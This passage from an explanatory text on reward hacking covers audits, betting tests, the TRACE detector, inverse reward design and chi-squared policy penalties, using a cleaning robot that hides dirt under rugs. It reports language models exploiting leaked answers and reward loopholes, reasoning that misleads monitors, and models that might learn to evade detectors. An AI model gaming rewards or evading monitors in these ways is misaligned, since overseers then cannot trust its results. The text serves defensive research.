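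1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percent. Replacing 0.95 with 0.30 and 0.05 with 0.70 gives the power in world B, which is 97 percent. Five labels are enough here, whereas no number of camera readings would be.

Smaller changes need many more labels. To notice a fall from 95 to 90 percent with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the inspector needs about

[(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

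checks. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 80 percent power. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the change, so audits are cheap for finding a collapse and expensive for finding a slow decline.

The inspector must check rooms that the current policy has produced, because in both worlds 95 percent of the clean-looking rooms from before optimisation are clean, and reweighting them by the new camera readings doesn't change that. The inspector should also choose rooms at random. If the inspector only visits the ground floor, a robot that covers dirt upstairs will pass every audit.

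An audit also becomes less reliable if the inspector misses covered dirt. Suppose the inspector overlooks half of it. In world B, 65 percent of the clean-looking rooms will then seem clean to the inspector, and the power of the five-room audit falls from 97 to 57 percent. If the inspector overlooks nine tenths of the covered dirt, the power is about 4 percent. An inspector who works from the robot's photographs overlooks all of it, so the audit adds no information beyond what the camera provides.

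### Using fewer labels

Labels are expensive, so some methods, such as MD3, request them only when something already looks wrong. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) does this with two tests in sequence. The first needs no labels. In one version, it tracks how uncertain the classifier is in its predictions, and reports a possible change when the average uncertainty rises by more than chance would explain. The second test requests labels for examples from before and after that point. It trains a classifier on the examples from one side and measures its error on those from the other, then compares this with the error it gets after shuffling examples between the two sides. If the errors are similar, it treats the report as a false alarm.

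This version requested between 13 and 35 percent of the labels on seven of eight artificial datasets. On USENET1, a real data stream, it used 31 percent of the labels and its classifier was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a standard detector that used every label and 57 percent for a classifier that was never updated.

The eighth artificial dataset had a pure concept shift. The method detected nothing, so it requested no labels, while three detectors that had all the labels found the changes reliably. Yu and colleagues explain that the second test can only remove false alarms, so the combination misses every change the first test misses. If the cleaning robot went from world A to world B, this approach would never trigger an inspection. Some audits therefore have to take place whether or not anything looks wrong.

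Routine audits also accumulate false alarms. An inspector who runs the five-room audit every week has about a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the robot never changes. Testing by betting avoids this. A fictitious bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1. So if nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the inspector looks.

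For the robot, a fair bet multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.32 for each clean room and by 0.70/0.05 = 14 for each dirty one. If 95 percent of clean-looking rooms are clean, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 14 ≈ 1. Two dirty rooms among the first three raise the wealth to about 62, which is enough for an alarm. A long run of clean rooms leaves very little wealth to build on, so in practice the bettor should stake only part of the wealth each time.

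Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, extend this method to use unlabelled inputs as well. At each step they train a model on a small batch of new labelled examples and use it to predict labels for a batch of unlabelled ones. They turn the predictions into a positive score K₀, which is higher when more of the predictions are positive. They then do the same with M datasets drawn from the old distribution, which gives scores K₁ to K_M. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by

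(M + 1) K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).

If nothing has changed, the new dataset is interchangeable with the others, and the wealth is multiplied by 1 on average. With M = 128, a new score twice as high as each of the others would almost double the wealth. The guarantee on false alarms holds even if the model's predictions are poor.

This is consistent with the proof that unlabelled inputs alone can't reveal a pure concept shift. The information about the new relation still comes from the labelled batch, and the unlabelled inputs help the test extract more of that information.

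The test must assume that one part of the distribution stays fixed. If P(x) is fixed, as in pure concept shift, a rejection means that P(y|x) has changed. If P(x|y) is fixed, as in prior shift, a rejection means that P(y) has changed. The move from world A to world B keeps P(x) fixed. But the robot's improvement from its original behaviour to world A satisfies neither assumption, so the test could raise an alarm when the robot had only become better at cleaning. Restricting the test to clean-looking rooms would avoid this, but the camera reading would then be the same in every room and couldn't help predict the label.

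The test also needs samples from the old distribution. If it uses an approximation instead, the false-alarm rate can rise by up to the total variation distance between the real and approximate data.

Tenzer and colleagues ran simulations with a yes-or-no input and label, using 15 labelled and 30 or 135 unlabelled examples per step. A combination of existing tests gained power when they added their bet to it, and gained most when the input was a weak predictor of the label. They also tested whether one language model was better than another at mathematics questions from at least one of two sources. A question's source was only weakly correlated with whether the answer was right, but with 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled questions per step, their test had more power than the best existing one. Their proof of power under concept shift covers only cases where the label becomes more likely for some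 inputs and less likely for none, so the robot's designer would have to define the label as "dirt remains".

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

A monitor can also measure something about how the agent earned its reward. For the cleaning robot, it could record dirt that the robot covered. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model worked it out.

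Reading a model's written reasoning can help expose a failing proxy reward, but the reasoning can be misleading. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on problems with loopholes. In one set-up, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the reward program accepted any negative number as correct. One model worked out 115,200 and then answered −115,200. Apart from the minus sign, nothing in its working looked unusual.

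Their detector, TRACE, measures how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can get the reward. It works as follows:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points, from near the beginning to the end.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average proxy reward. For mathematics, this is an average over five sampled answers.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.

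Suppose an honest model gets an average reward of 0.1 until it has used 80 percent of its reasoning, and the reward then rises steadily to 1. The area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used is 0.19. A model that copies the answer from the problem number might get 0.9 at every point, for an area of 0.9. TRACE flags hacking if the area exceeds the average for the same model before training.

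Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which were large language models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of hacks detected) and has a maximum of 1. For a model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once hacking had begun.

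TRACE can also help identify an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided the responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished them. It correctly named the leaked problem number. When they instead grouped the responses by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning, the language model did not find the loophole. A designer who knows which variable the reward omits can start to measure it, or remove the loophole.

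TRACE relies on hacking taking less reasoning than solving the problem. A model that can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or that keeps writing after it has found the answer, also gets a high score. If the model could already hack before training, the threshold will be too high. One small model learned to skip its reasoning, which left no reasoning to cut short. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack in ways that need the full reasoning, though they did not test this. That would change the relation between the score and hacking, which is concept shift in the detector.

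One can also perturb the evaluator, or what it evaluates, and see how the score changes. In the robot's case, someone could lift every rug and check the rooms again with the same camera. The share of rooms that look clean would fall from 90 to 85.5 percent in world A, and from 90 to 27 percent in world B, because the covered dirt would now be visible.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues used this sort of test to decide which responses counted as hacking. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model would fail, or scored the same response with a reward program that had no loophole. These tests are reliable, but they only work for loopholes the tester already knows about.

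In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. On 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled, the combination had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. They chose the thresholds by cross-validation on these same episodes, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Their January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, applies the idea of perturbing the evaluator to language models as well.

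The six original detectors use different information. One learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags episodes with many unusual ones, so it adds information about how the agent earned its reward. Another checks for attempts to tamper with the program that computes the reward. But two compare the proxy reward with the true one, for example by flagging a drop of more than 0.5 in their correlation. They could do this because a panel of experts had agreed on a measurable true objective for each environment. Such a measure effectively labels every episode, so a designer who had one could train on it directly. The combined figures therefore don't show how well the detectors would work without one.

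### Treating the written reward as evidence

Unlike the responses above, which look for a failure after it has begun, inverse reward design tries to prevent one by making the agent uncertain about what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward is only evidence about the designer's intent, and is good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind.

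In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward for these situations without thinking about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, a literal reading of the reward gives no reason to avoid it.

The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ counts the path's features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w* the ones that capture the designer's intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

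P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the intended weights are w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ′) over every reward the designer might have written, where φ′ is the average feature count that reward would have produced in training.

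If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every φ′. The weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, so it affects neither exp(β w·φ̃) nor Z(w). The written reward therefore leaves the posterior for that weight the same as the prior.

This uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a detour around it takes 10 steps. The robot thinks the lava could be worth −20, 0 or +20 points, with equal probability. The direct route is worth −4 on average and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises the average walks through the lava. In the worst case, the direct route is worth −24 and the detour is still worth −10, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

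Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a grid world. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

This was also true in a test of reward hacking, where two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors read as the target.

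In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. With inverse reward design, it still tended to avoid lava, because lava produced unfamiliar numbers and many rewards that would have penalised them fitted the training behaviour equally well. Both this robot and the literal one did worse when the written reward used labels from a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The method had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

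Inverse reward design can therefore make an agent cautious about a feature that nobody has named, but only if the feature affects the numbers the agent receives. Suppose the cleaning robot records nothing that distinguishes a clean floor from covered dirt. Both outcomes then have the same φ, so w·φ is the same for both under every possible w. Uncertainty about the weights gives the robot no reason to avoid covering the dirt, and it will clean or cover, whichever takes less work.

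The second limitation is the assumption that optimising the written reward in the training environment produces good behaviour. This matters more than the first limitation when reward hacking begins in that environment. If covering dirt is the best way to earn the cleaning robot's reward in the training rooms, the robot will infer that its designer approves of covering dirt. Inverse reward design is therefore poorly suited to robots that discover a loophole in a familiar place, though it suits robots that move to unfamiliar ones.

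Worst-case planning also misses out on unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest asking the designer instead, and much of the later work does this.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer compare several rewards and choose the one that leads to the best behaviour in training. The method selects the comparisons that should be most informative about the intended reward, and it substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in new environments. The designer can also set the weights of particular features while the others stay fixed, as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a reward for each of several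 environments, and combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about one intended reward.

Other researchers start from behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calculates a posterior over the rewards that could explain a language model's behaviour, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that the behaviour leaves the model's objective ambiguous. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features that a person's demonstrations give little information about. It then names such a feature, for example the robot's distance to a laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks people which of several behaviours they prefer, and aims the questions at these features.

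Such questions would help if the cleaning robot recorded rugs but didn't know whether its designer minded them. They don't help with a feature missing from the robot's list. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that a list of candidate features is available, though it notes that a language model could write one from a description of the task. A longer list would be more likely to include the omitted variable.

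### Limiting how far the policy moves

A designer who knows that the robot behaves acceptably now can also require its behaviour to stay fairly similar as it improves. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can limit the harm from a flawed proxy even if nobody detects the flaw.

Like their definition of reward hacking, the result starts from a base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under this policy, which must be positive. Let Δproxy and Δtrue be the changes in average proxy and true reward from the base policy to the new one, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

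Δtrue ≥ (1/r) × [Δproxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy has changed the frequencies of states and actions. It equals C² − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient in Tang and colleagues' bound.

The inequality has a short proof. Rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let e = proxy − r × true for each state and action. Under the base policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². Under the new policy, its mean is Δproxy − r × Δtrue. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, implies that changing the frequencies can't raise the mean of e by more than its old standard deviation times √χ². So

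Δproxy − r × Δtrue ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²),

and rearranging gives the bound.

For the cleaning robot, r is 0.94. The proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90 in both worlds, but χ² is about 0.4 in world A and 12.4 in world B, where covered dirt has become 21 times as common. In percentage points, the bound guarantees that true success rises by at least 21 in world A and allows it to fall by as much as 31 in world B. True success actually rises by 28.5 points in world A and falls by 30 in world B.

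Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise

average proxy reward − λ √χ²,

where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy times √(1 − r²). For the robot, λ is about 0.17. The base policy scores 0.60, world A 0.80 and world B 0.31, so the penalised score ranks the three in the same order as true success. No alarm goes off and nobody inspects a room. Covering dirt simply stops being worthwhile, because it was rare under the base policy and becoming much more common carries a large penalty.

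The usual RLHF penalty instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² when rare behaviour becomes common. The penalty also compares action probabilities in each state rather than how often the policy visits each state. Small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

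Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In one, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, which is close to what the cleaning robot does with rugs. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
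| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every policy did much worse than the base policy when there was no penalty, and better than it with the χ² penalty. In the RLHF experiment, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ². The "true reward" in that experiment was a larger and more robust reward model, not people's actual judgements.

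The penalty needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement on that policy. It also discourages useful new behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy gained about 1 point over the base policy, while training on the true reward gained almost 10. If the cleaning robot could learn an excellent technique that the base policy never used, χ² would be infinite and the penalty would rule the technique out. χ² is also hard to calculate for large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

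The protection also depends on what the states and actions include. Like Tang and colleagues' bound, this one fails if the designer calculates it from camera readings alone. It would then falsely guarantee a rise of at least 21 points in world B, where true success falls by 30. The record of the robot's behaviour has to differ between covering dirt and cleaning it, but the designer doesn't have to know that covering dirt is the problem.

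Setting the size of the penalty also requires some labels, because r is a correlation with the true reward. The table's results use the best penalty size of each type, which nobody could identify in a real application without measuring true reward. A small sample of labels can be badly misleading. A designer who inspected 20 clean-looking rooms before optimisation would have a 36 percent chance of finding no covered dirt. If they found none, they would estimate r as 1, which would make λ zero and remove the penalty.
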